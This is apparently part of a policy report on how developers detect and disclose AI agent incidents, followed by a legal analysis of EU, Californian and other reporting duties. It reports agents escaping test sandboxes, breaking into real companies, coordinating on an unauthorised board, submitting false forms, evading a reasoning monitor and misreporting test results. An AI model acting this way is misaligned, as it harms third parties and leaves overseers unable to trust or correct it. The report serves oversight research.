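Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a program that compares an agent's report with its log. It uses a language model to pick out each checkable claim, search the agent's earlier actions for evidence, and explain its verdict. It looks for common faults, such as claiming that a test passed when the test was run on a different version of the code.

They tested it on 419 real reports, checking its results against human annotators' judgements. FaithDetector scored 93.06% on macro-F1, a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms and gives equal weight to accurate and inaccurate reports. The same language model scored about 13 percentage points lower when the researchers simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. Developers have also used language models to search their own transcripts for unauthorised actions, as the next section describes.

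This kind of check works only if the log contains the relevant evidence. Yang and colleagues sorted 395 disputed claims by type but could not classify 56 (14%) because the records did not show what state the work had been in.

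## How developers found their agents' unauthorised actions in 2026

A log helps a developer check an agent's work only if someone reads it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both learned that agents they were testing had entered or misused other organisations' computer systems. Anthropic had kept transcripts of several of these actions for months without knowing what was in them, and did not find one from January until August.

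### The attack on Hugging Face

In the best-known case, the victim noticed before the developer did. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July during a cybersecurity test, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The agents had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and made this public the next day.

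METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August. It reported that about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, published a separate report the same day.

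Complete logs can show how many agents took part and how many messages they sent, but the agents' motives are harder to establish. METR thought the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. METR based this interpretation on what the agents did and wrote, and Anthropic soon found that it had misjudged its own models on similar evidence.

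### How Anthropic searched its transcripts

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look at its own tests. On 23 July it began searching the transcripts of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. It found suspicious transcripts that day and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations.

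Irregular, an outside company, had built the tests involved. In each one, Claude's task was to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew.

In the incident that Anthropic considered the most damaging, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database containing several hundred rows of customer or business data. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful program in a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it before the library removed it about an hour later. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. By 30 July, Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations, and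 neither had noticed the intrusion.

The search then went through several more rounds.

| Search | What Anthropic examined | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| 23–24 July | 141,006 cybersecurity test runs | Three incidents, the earliest from April |
| August | Transcripts that the July search had missed | A fourth incident, from January |
| Reported on 9 September | About 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work | The same four incidents and no others as severe |
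| Reported on 9 October | A wider range of tests, including those with deliberate internet access | Less severe cases, including a false police tip and unauthorised form submissions |

In its September report, Anthropic explained that it had used AI agents for the July search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The agents missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff found these in August while gathering transcripts for METR's upcoming review of the first three incidents.

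The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026), the model had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but a fault in the test software prevented this, and it tried seven more times. It then entered a third party's computer, took control of it, collected passwords and read one person's private information. The run ended only when the model reached its token limit. A monitor for repeated attempts to quit could have flagged this run in January without assessing what the model believed.

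Anthropic first scanned the 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. One person working full-time would have needed about 380 years to review them at five minutes each.

The search found all four known incidents again, but this is only weak evidence that it missed nothing. A search that caught half of all serious incidents would still have a 6% chance of finding all four (0.5^4 ≈ 0.06). At the usual 95% confidence level, the result rules out only detection rates below about 47%. This bound assumes that Anthropic did not adjust the search to find these four.

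Anthropic first looked for more incidents as serious as those from the summer, found none, and then searched for milder ones, according to a passage of its October report quoted in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026). Its September statement that there were no other cases of similar or worse severity could therefore have been accurate while dozens of lesser incidents remained in its files.

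### Why nobody had read the transcripts

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) says that the company had strengthened security around its own systems and its internal use of agents but had overlooked evaluations, especially those built by third parties. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most tests it ran automated checks on only a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

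Sampling is a poor way to catch rare events. Three of Anthropic's four incidents each occurred in a single run, so checking a hypothetical 5% of runs would have given a 5% chance of selecting any one of them. The Opus 4.7 attack took place in four runs, so the chance of selecting at least one would have been about 19% (1 − 0.95^4 ≈ 0.19). The automated check would also have had to recognise the intrusion, at a time when staff believed that the tests had no connection to the internet.

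Anthropic has since built a monitor that runs during tests. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. In Anthropic's trials, this kind of live monitor reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. Another monitor, which reviews the model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted this. Developers who use one language model to check another's transcripts therefore need to compare the reasoning with the actions and their results.

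### What the first report got wrong

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as the developer intends. It said the models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

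Researchers reran the models from chosen points in the transcripts, sometimes changing the evidence the models saw. When Mythos 5 was given clearer evidence that its environment was real, it acknowledged more risk of harm but carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been reckless in pursuing its task.

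The reruns also undermined the most reassuring part of the July report. The internal research model had stopped its attack after recognising that the target was real, which Anthropic cited as a hopeful sign while warning against reading too much into three incidents. When researchers reran the same situation, the model kept attacking in most attempts, so the original outcome may have been luck. Investigators need access to the model itself to learn how often it would repeat an action, because a transcript records only one run.

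In July Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.7 had taken login credentials and gained access to a database. The September summary adds that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An error record based only on the July report would have understated the harm, which is a reason to require follow-up reports as well as a quick first notice.

Anthropic turned the incidents into new tests. One is a deliberately faulty exercise that the model cannot solve without going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic cautions that the attempts were simulated and may not predict what the models would do on the real internet. It had previously reported milder forms of the same behaviour, but its pre-release testing had not revealed that the problem was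 this severe.

### What Anthropic withheld

The July report did not name the three organisations. Anthropic promised to publish a lightly redacted transcript from Mythos 5, which it released with its September analysis, but withheld the other transcripts to protect the organisations affected. It also gave METR wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and allowed employees to share confidential information with METR's investigators. The agreement with METR runs for an initial eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it.

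The October report again left out names at the request of some affected parties, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. *Mô hình AI của Anthropic vượt giới hạn*, a Vietnamese article based on the Washington Post's reporting, says names were also left out because identifying government agencies could expose weaknesses in their websites. It adds that Anthropic did not say how many incidents it had found.

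These are reasonable grounds for withholding names. An organisation that has just learned of a break-in may need time to repair its systems, and attackers also read public notices. But publishing the total number of incidents would not identify anyone, and without it, readers cannot tell how many cases the published examples represent. Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety organisation Nightingale Collective, said that the disclosures fell short and urged Anthropic to investigate the causes further.

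### The false police tip and the visa forms

On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it filled in the tip form, claiming to have seen someone matching a description near the scene. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal data and sending anything destructive, but not submitting forms.

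Anthropic's Claude submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia crime website. The website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police had not known about the tip until then, but they later found it in their records, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Anthropic said the model seemed to be producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone.

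Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the US State Department's website. A department spokesman said all were incomplete and officials had not processed any, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. The department also said nobody had hacked its systems. Anthropic's October report describes a model that could not use a practice version of a government form, found the real website and submitted the form there. The report does not name the agency, and the figure of 20 came from the State Department.

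Sources disagree about when the model submitted most of the applications. PJ Media dates 19 to August 2025 and one to May 2026. HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates one to May 2026 and 19 to August 2026. The calculations below use the HuffPost dates. If PJ Media is right, Anthropic took more than a year to discover most of the applications.

### OpenAI's agents and the Medicare portal

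In June an OpenAI agent breached a web portal linked to Australia's public healthcare system, Medicare. A parliamentary committee complained that nobody disclosed the breach until September, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to the inquiry and said the company had added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model accesses the internet without permission.

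Outsiders discovered some of the other activity involving OpenAI's agents. On 4 September Nightingale Collective reported finding about 18,000 posts by AI agents on a little-known German wiki. The agents had used the site to share answers to a web research task and discuss how to get around restrictions. They identified themselves as OpenAI's, and the company confirmed the incident.

Transluce, a research lab, recorded a failed attempt by agents to attack the US Education Department's website. The agents were presumably linked to OpenAI, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. OpenAI had earlier disclosed that its agents had interacted in unintended ways with the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau.

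Outsiders could find the wiki posts because the posts were on a public website, but would have had little chance of finding the visa applications, which only Anthropic and the State Department could see.

The UK AI Security Institute, an outside tester, found another case. On 4 August it reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

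### How long each discovery took

The next table gives the dates in 2026. A dash means that the sources named in this section do not give a date.

| Case | Event | Developer found it | Affected party told | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 enters a third party's system | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Earliest incident in Anthropic's July report | April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
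| Visa form, 1 application | May | Late September | 8 October | 9 October |
| Medicare portal | June | – | – | September |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Already knew | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Philadelphia police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |
| Visa forms, 19 applications | August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October |

Where only the month is known, the lags below are ranges from the shortest to the longest possible. "Late September" means the 21st to the 30th.

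| Case | Found first by | Days from event to developer's discovery | Days from discovery to notice | Days from event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 182–242 | 39 at most | 221–251 |
| Earliest July-reported incident | Anthropic | 85–114 | 3 | 91–120 |
| Visa form, 1 application | Anthropic | 113–152 | 8–17 | 131–161 |
| Medicare portal | – | – | – | 63–121 |
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | 7–9 | – | 3–5 |
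| Philadelphia police tip | Anthropic | 72 | 9 | 83 |
| Visa forms, 19 applications | Anthropic | 21–60 | 8–17 | 39–69 |

OpenAI identified its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack within days, after the victim had raised the alarm. Anthropic took weeks or months to discover its agents' unauthorised actions when nobody outside the company had noticed them. During such a delay, an affected organisation that does not know an agent has copied its passwords has no reason to change them. Its own records of the intrusion may also have expired by the time it is told.

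Most of the known delay came before discovery, and a reporting deadline would have started only at discovery. The Philadelphia police waited 81 days for notice, and Anthropic found the tip only after 72 of them. A rule requiring notice within three days of discovery would have cut the wait to 75 days. If Anthropic had also searched its transcripts every two weeks and found the tip that way, the wait would have been at most 17 days.

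The known detection lags are probably shorter than the true ones, because a list drawn up in October can include recent events only if someone found them quickly. An event from August that takes seven months to discover will not appear in any list until the following March.

### Openness and delay

Anthropic presented its July findings as the result of a proactive review and encouraged other developers to carry out similar reviews. Some evidence supports that description. The two organisations it had reached had noticed nothing, so they would probably never have learned of the intrusions if Anthropic had kept quiet. Anthropic also published a correction to its own explanation, and the correction made its models look worse.

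OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face helped another firm, as the argument for disclosure predicts. Three days after OpenAI described its failure, Anthropic had found three incidents in its own files. Other firms benefit from a frank account in the same way in the ten-firm example from the first section. People outside the industry also benefited, because the affected organisations could start repairing their systems.

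Anthropic also said that the cases in its October report had minimal real-world impact, which is correct as far as anyone knows. The police never acted on the tip because a spam filter caught it, and they have not explained why it did. The State Department never processed the visa applications because they were incomplete. Anthropic had put neither obstacle in place, so the small impact is weak evidence of how well it controlled its agents. Both cases are near misses in the sense used here. A similar tip with more convincing details might have taken up detectives' time or directed suspicion at an innocent person.

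The Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and objected that an AI company could affect the city's systems without the city's knowledge. Anthropic could have detected the tip sooner only by searching its transcripts earlier. The nine days between discovery and notice are harder to defend, since a telephone call would have been enough. In July Anthropic had taken no more than three days to notify the organisations it could reach. It may have needed longer in October to work through many small cases, but it could have given the police a preliminary warning in the meantime.

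Police officials later met representatives of Anthropic, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026). The police published their account on 9 October, hours before Anthropic published its report. CBS News reported in *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) that Anthropic had already been planning to publish, so the criticism does not seem to have forced the disclosure.

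Australian officials had a stronger complaint, because the breach involved the Medicare portal, part of a national health system, and was more serious than an unwanted form. The parliamentary committee cited the gap between June and September as evidence that Australia needed better safeguards for its data. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support compulsory reporting of such incidents, which suggests that even the company thought voluntary disclosure was not enough.

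Muncaster reports that OpenAI blamed part of the difficulty on the lack of a clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour, especially when it does not resemble an ordinary security breach, and said it was working on a framework. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied that companies first need ways to detect agents that are communicating and coordinating. His point fits the evidence, since a disclosure standard would not have helped with a transcript nobody had read, although it could have shortened the nine days in Philadelphia.

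### What outsiders cannot check

In a voluntary report, the developer decides which transcripts to search, what counts as an incident and how much to publish. Anthropic described its September search in unusual detail, but its list of sources includes "many" evaluations outside cybersecurity, not all of them. It also says that it generally stores the records of benchmark tests, without saying how many it did not store. Outsiders cannot tell whether the transcripts missing from the search were trivial.

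Incidents involving paying customers would be even harder to find after several months if Anthropic still follows its 2025 default of deleting most inputs and outputs after 30 days.

METR's access allows some independent verification, but reading random transcripts would not establish whether the search was complete. If investigators read 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts from the roughly 472 million that the first scan did not flag, and found no incidents, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 contained one. There could still be more than 400,000 incidents at that rate. The true number is surely far lower, but investigators could not establish that from a sample of this size.

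Investigators could test the search by adding 60 realistic transcripts of unauthorised actions, without telling the people who run it which ones were added, and counting how many it finds. If it found all 60, they could be about 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of similar cases (0.95^60 ≈ 0.05). The test would need mild cases such as the police tip as well as break-ins, because a search that reliably finds stolen passwords may miss a form that an agent should not have submitted.

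Developers also have some say in who reviews them. The day before Anthropic announced its agreement with METR, the Financial Times reported that the company had not given the UK AI Security Institute its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, to test before release. METR can investigate the four incidents, but its agreement with Anthropic does not let it see transcripts held by OpenAI or any other developer.

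## Reporting and logging duties in the EU AI Act

The developers in the previous section disclosed incidents voluntarily, but the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes some logs and reports compulsory. These rules mainly cover "high-risk" systems, which include AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts and toys, and AI for sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and running power grids. A separate rule covers the most capable general-purpose models. Several of these duties do not apply yet.

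### From log to report

Five articles of the EU AI Act determine whether anyone would discover, for example, that an employer's software for scoring job applications has a fault that lowers women's scores.

Article 12 requires the provider, the Act's term for the developer, to build the system so that it automatically records events throughout its lifetime. The log must help identify risks and monitor how the system works. The Act lists minimum contents, such as the time of each use and the input that produced a match, only for remote biometric identification. A provider of recruitment software has to work out which events are relevant. Its log may lack the model version or the application text, which an investigator would need to explain a low score.

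Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to keep the logs under their control. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months may be too short. Anthropic took 182 to 242 days to find its January incident, and logs kept for only six months might have been deleted by then.

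Article 26 also requires the employer to monitor the software and to tell the provider about serious incidents. Under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. The provider would probably discover the lower scores at this stage, because one employer may have too few applicants to notice a pattern. But Article 72 refers only to data that deployers "may" provide, so an employer could withhold its logs. If the provider finds a serious incident, Article 73 requires it to report the incident to the authorities.

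Article 72 requires providers to look for problems with their AI systems, whereas the American crash-reporting order only requires carmakers to report crashes they learn about. Providers can decide how to monitor their systems. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, including an optional template.

### What counts as a serious incident

The definition is in Article 3(49), which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

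- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

In 2024, *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* pointed out that a uniform threshold for "serious" would be difficult to apply, and DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism of vague and undefined terms. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) is meant to make these terms more precise. Under the draft, a significant drop in accuracy or a temporary outage counts as an incident or malfunction, but is reportable only if it leads to one of the listed harms. The AI counts as a cause if the harm would probably not have happened without it, even when a person made the final decision. For example, it is still a cause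 if a doctor relies on its wrong analysis of a scan, but it may not be if the user makes an unforeseeable error.

Under the draft, property damage would be reportable only if it exceeded 5% of the purchase price (€1,000 for a €20,000 machine) and left the property unfit for its intended use. Infringements of fundamental rights would be reportable only if they interfered significantly with those rights on a large scale. The Act does not describe these infringements as "serious", but the Commission argues that the reporting duty covers only serious incidents. If the recruitment software excluded candidates because of their gender, which is one of the draft's examples, the infringement would be reportable, but a single unfair rejection probably would not be.

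Other EU laws narrow the duty further. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 covers only infringements of fundamental rights, because device law already covers physical harm. The wider definition of a malfunction would therefore make little difference to the pneumonia software described in the section on medicines. The same restriction applies to sensitive uses where the provider has equivalent reporting duties under another law. The Commission's draft applies this restriction to AI that manages critical infrastructure, which leaves few cases for the Act's rule on infrastructure failures. Cars and aircraft are outside Article 73 altogether. Machinery is now outside it too, but the Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

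### Deadlines and incomplete reports

The table compares the reporting time limits for high-risk systems with those in the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The first set comes from the European Commission's *Article 73*, an official online edition of the amended text, and the second from act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

| Consequence | High-risk system (Article 73) | General-purpose model (Code) |
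|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious incident that is also a "widespread infringement" | 2 days | No separate limit |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate limit | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days | 15 days |

A widespread infringement is a breach of EU law that harms, or is likely to harm, the collective interests of people in several member states. The limit would be 15 days if the recruitment software discriminated in one country, but it might be two days if the same provider's software did so in three countries at once.

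These limits are maximums, and the provider must report immediately once it establishes a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. The maximum period starts when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. Suppose the employer discovers on 1 March that the software is rejecting women. The Commission's draft gives the employer 24 hours to tell the provider. If the provider hears on 2 March, its 15 days end on 17 March. But if its engineers conclude on 6 March that the software is probably responsible, it must report then.

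The phrase about the deployer is ambiguous. It probably refers to a deployer that has to report in the provider's place because it cannot reach the provider. Under the draft, a provider counts as unreachable after 24 hours without an answer. On the other reading, a deployer that told no one about an incident for 15 days would put the provider in breach before the provider knew about it.

A provider that does not know the cause can submit an incomplete report and complete it later. Article 73 sets no deadline for the complete report, but it requires the provider to investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. The provider must also tell the authorities before it investigates in a way that alters the system and could affect a later analysis of the causes. The draft's examples of such alterations include software updates, changes to log files and switching off monitoring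 tools. The text does not require the provider to wait for permission, so notifying the authorities need not delay an urgent repair for long.

Once it has the report, the national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, which can include withdrawing the product from the market.

### General-purpose models with systemic risk

Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. As Ansari notes, the Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. These providers must track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible remedies, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. Reports are due "without undue delay", with no set number of days.

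The Code of Practice, finalised in July 2025, provides the missing numbers. Signing it is voluntary for developers. A developer that follows the code can use it to demonstrate compliance, but doing so does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

Under the Code, the first report describes the harm, the chain of events and the model's involvement. The developer updates this report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then sends a final report within 60 days. A developer that never resolves the incident has to keep sending updates but has no deadline for the final report.

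The Code is more specific about causes than Article 73. The developer must provide a root cause analysis that covers the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguard that failed or was bypassed. It must also report related patterns from its monitoring, which can include near misses. This is close to the evidence that investigators of AI agents want, although the Code requires only an analysis, not the complete logs. The Commission's report template is less suited to reporting in stages. act legal would have expected a clear field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Without one, an official with three reports on the same incident could mistake an early guess about the cause for the final explanation.

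### What applies in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying high-risk systems and the duties in Articles 12, 19 and 26. These sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. For some products, the Commission may limit the logging duties where other EU law already gives equivalent protection.

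Articles 72 and 73 belong to Chapter IX, which the Omnibus did not postpone. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general start date remained 2 August 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives that date for incident reporting. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* concludes that the Omnibus brought the monitoring and reporting duties forward for AI in some regulated products. The original wording, in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, delayed the classification of these products "and the corresponding obligations" until August 2027, whereas the new wording delays only the sections it names.

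Providers' duties to monitor their systems and report serious incidents formally took effect in August 2026, but they seem to bind almost no one. The article that defines high-risk systems does not apply yet, although a court might still use it to interpret Article 73. The amended Article 111 is a bigger obstacle. If a high-risk system reaches the market before the postponed rules start, the Act applies to its provider only if the design changes significantly after that date. Every high-risk system on sale in December 2026 falls into this group. Article 73 is therefore better read as being in force but not yet requiring providers of these systems to report.

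A recital to the Omnibus extends this exemption to new units of the same type and model, so an unchanged product first sold in 2026 could still be exempt in 2030. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

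The Article 73 guidance was due by 2 August 2025. The Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template for high-risk systems on 26 September 2025 and accepted comments until 7 November, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). It is unclear whether the Commission has since adopted a final version.

### Would the Medicare breach have been reportable?

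Article 73 would not have applied to the OpenAI agent that breached a health portal in June 2026, even if the portal had belonged to a member state and the agent had opened patients' files. The article had not yet taken effect, and a general-use agent does not become a high-risk system by entering a health portal, because the classification depends on the provider's intended purpose for the system.

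Article 55 is more promising, but OpenAI might have been able to rely on the Act's exclusion for research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI promised monitoring that lets staff stop training, which suggests that the breach happened during training. An agent that gets out of its training environment acts in the real world, but an accident probably does not count as a real-world test. The exclusion would be harder to invoke if the agent ran on a model already on sale, or if OpenAI was using the agent for ordinary company work. Ansari cites research concluding that the Act covers systems that developers use internally, with narrow exceptions.

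If the Act did apply, the next step would be to compare the breach with the four kinds of harm. Nobody has reported a death or an injury. Opening files does not disrupt a health service, although permanently destroying patient records might. Opening files also does not damage property in any obvious way.

That leaves fundamental rights, which in the EU include the protection of personal data. Unauthorised access to medical files could infringe the laws that protect this right. If regulators borrowed the large-scale test from the draft on high-risk systems, access to 200,000 files would probably qualify, but access to two probably would not.

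The Code, which OpenAI has signed, is clearer because its list includes serious cybersecurity breaches and cyberattacks. An attack by the company's own model on a health portal fits that wording, although OpenAI could argue that the category concerns attacks on the model and its infrastructure. OpenAI would probably have had to report the breach to the AI Office within five days of learning of it, unless the exclusion for development applied. Under the Act's own definition, whether the breach was reportable depends on how many people's files the agent opened.

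Even then, the portal's operator might not have learned of the breach, because the Act obliges OpenAI to tell the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, but not the organisation whose files its agent had opened. EU data protection law would oblige the operator to report the breach once it knew about it.

### Near misses

Sidhu and colleagues point out that the definition of a serious incident rests mainly on harm that has already happened. If power grid software issues a dangerous shutdown command and an engineer cancels it in time, the event does not count as a serious incident because it caused no disruption.

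In its draft, the Commission argues that a high threshold spares authorities from reports that require no action. The concern is reasonable, because if near misses were 300 times as common as harmful events, as one healthcare estimate suggests, an authority that expected 100 serious incidents could receive another 30,000 reports.

The Act also has a separate duty to report hazards. A deployer that has reason to think normal use of a system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights must inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, according to the Polish newspaper Gazeta Prawna. The grid operator would have to report under this rule if it believed the software might order another shutdown. If it treated the event as a one-off, the authority would not learn of it and could not notice if five other operators had made the same judgement. This duty is also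 among the postponed rules. Voluntary near-miss reports would help to fill the gap without overloading the authorities with compulsory reports.

### Several systems and several events

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the draft guidance assumes a single AI system and a single event. They describe pricing algorithms at German petrol stations that reacted to one another until prices rose, without anyone arranging it. They also cite a cyberattack in which the attacker split the work into innocuous-looking tasks for Anthropic's Claude, none of which would clearly have been reportable on its own.

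The draft allows for indirect causes, and two systems can both be causes of the same harm. If a faulty forecast from one system leads another to cut off a district's electricity, removing either system would have prevented the harm. The test fails when there are more causes than necessary. Suppose ten pricing systems push up prices together and any nine would have had the same effect. Each provider can then say that the harm would have happened without its system.

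The Commission could fix this without writing a new definition. Its draft quotes the OECD's definition of an AI incident, which covers "a series of events" and "one or more AI systems", and aims to align with the OECD where possible. Article 72 also requires providers to analyse how their systems interact with other AI systems where this is relevant. New guidance would not help with the petrol pricing and share trading examples, though. Neither is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 73 would not cover them however the Commission defined an incident. Nor would guidance be binding, as Fernández Ashman and colleagues assume. Its purpose is to help providers comply.

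They also want a way for users, researchers and whistleblowers to report incidents. The Act already lets anyone complain to an authority about a suspected infringement, and EU whistleblower law protects employees who report one. But a researcher may see harm without knowing whether anyone broke the law, and the draft has no form for reporting such cases.

### Reporting to the authority that can punish

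Reporting under Article 73 again raises the conflict between learning and punishment, because providers report to an authority that can order their products off the market. Pilots, by contrast, report to NASA, which cannot impose fines. The Commission's draft also lists accountability among the purposes of reporting, alongside early warning and corrective action.

Gazeta Prawna writes that a report under the Act is not in itself an admission of liability, but Article 73 contains no such clause. The Omnibus lets the AI Office use information from its investigations only for the purposes of the Act. Those purposes include fines, so the limit gives providers little protection.

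The case for the EU keeping penalties even for companies that report is that Article 73 concerns deaths, serious injuries and comparable harm. Aviation does not waive penalties for accidents either, and a company should not escape responsibility for a death by reporting it. This argument is sound for the fault that caused the harm, but the authority could still promise not to use a company's disclosures about other weaknesses to punish it. For example, a provider that investigates one discriminatory recruitment tool might find the same fault in two more before they have harmed anyone. It has a reason to mention them only if doing so does not make its position worse.

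### Who can read the reports

Most reports will go to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office receives reports on most high-risk systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and on AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Office passes the relevant information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. National authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident.

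If an incident involves fundamental rights, the market surveillance authority must inform the public bodies that protect them, such as an equality body. The Omnibus lets these bodies request documents from the authority when they need them for their work. An equality body could therefore ask for the recruitment provider's documents. Article 73 gives no such right to a rejected applicant, another employer considering buying the software, or a competing developer whose product may have the same fault.

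Neither Article 55 nor Article 73 requires anyone to publish a report or creates a public register of reports, so outsiders cannot tell how many the authorities have received. The Act's confidentiality rules also protect trade secrets. It is unclear whether any report has become public. The AI Office must publish certain decisions on the AI systems it supervises, including findings that a company broke the rules, along with the company's name and any fine. An incident that leads to such a decision may become public that way.

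## Reporting duties in the United States and Australia

California's SB 53 has required developers of the most capable AI models to report certain incidents to the state since 1 January 2026. The law's first prominent test came in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. State officials concluded that the attack fell below the reporting threshold. New York and Illinois use the same definition of a reportable incident. The US federal government has told developers to report incidents but has not specified a penalty, and Australia has agreed to consider making reporting mandatory.

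### Who has to report in California

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which are those that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). This threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes a systemic risk. If a frontier developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it counts as a large frontier developer and has extra duties.

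Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident", but the Act's fines apply only to large ones. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue to impose one. A company with revenue of $400 million that trained a model above the threshold would have to report incidents but would face no fine under the Act for failing to do so.

The Act lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

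1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs), or alters or copies them without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
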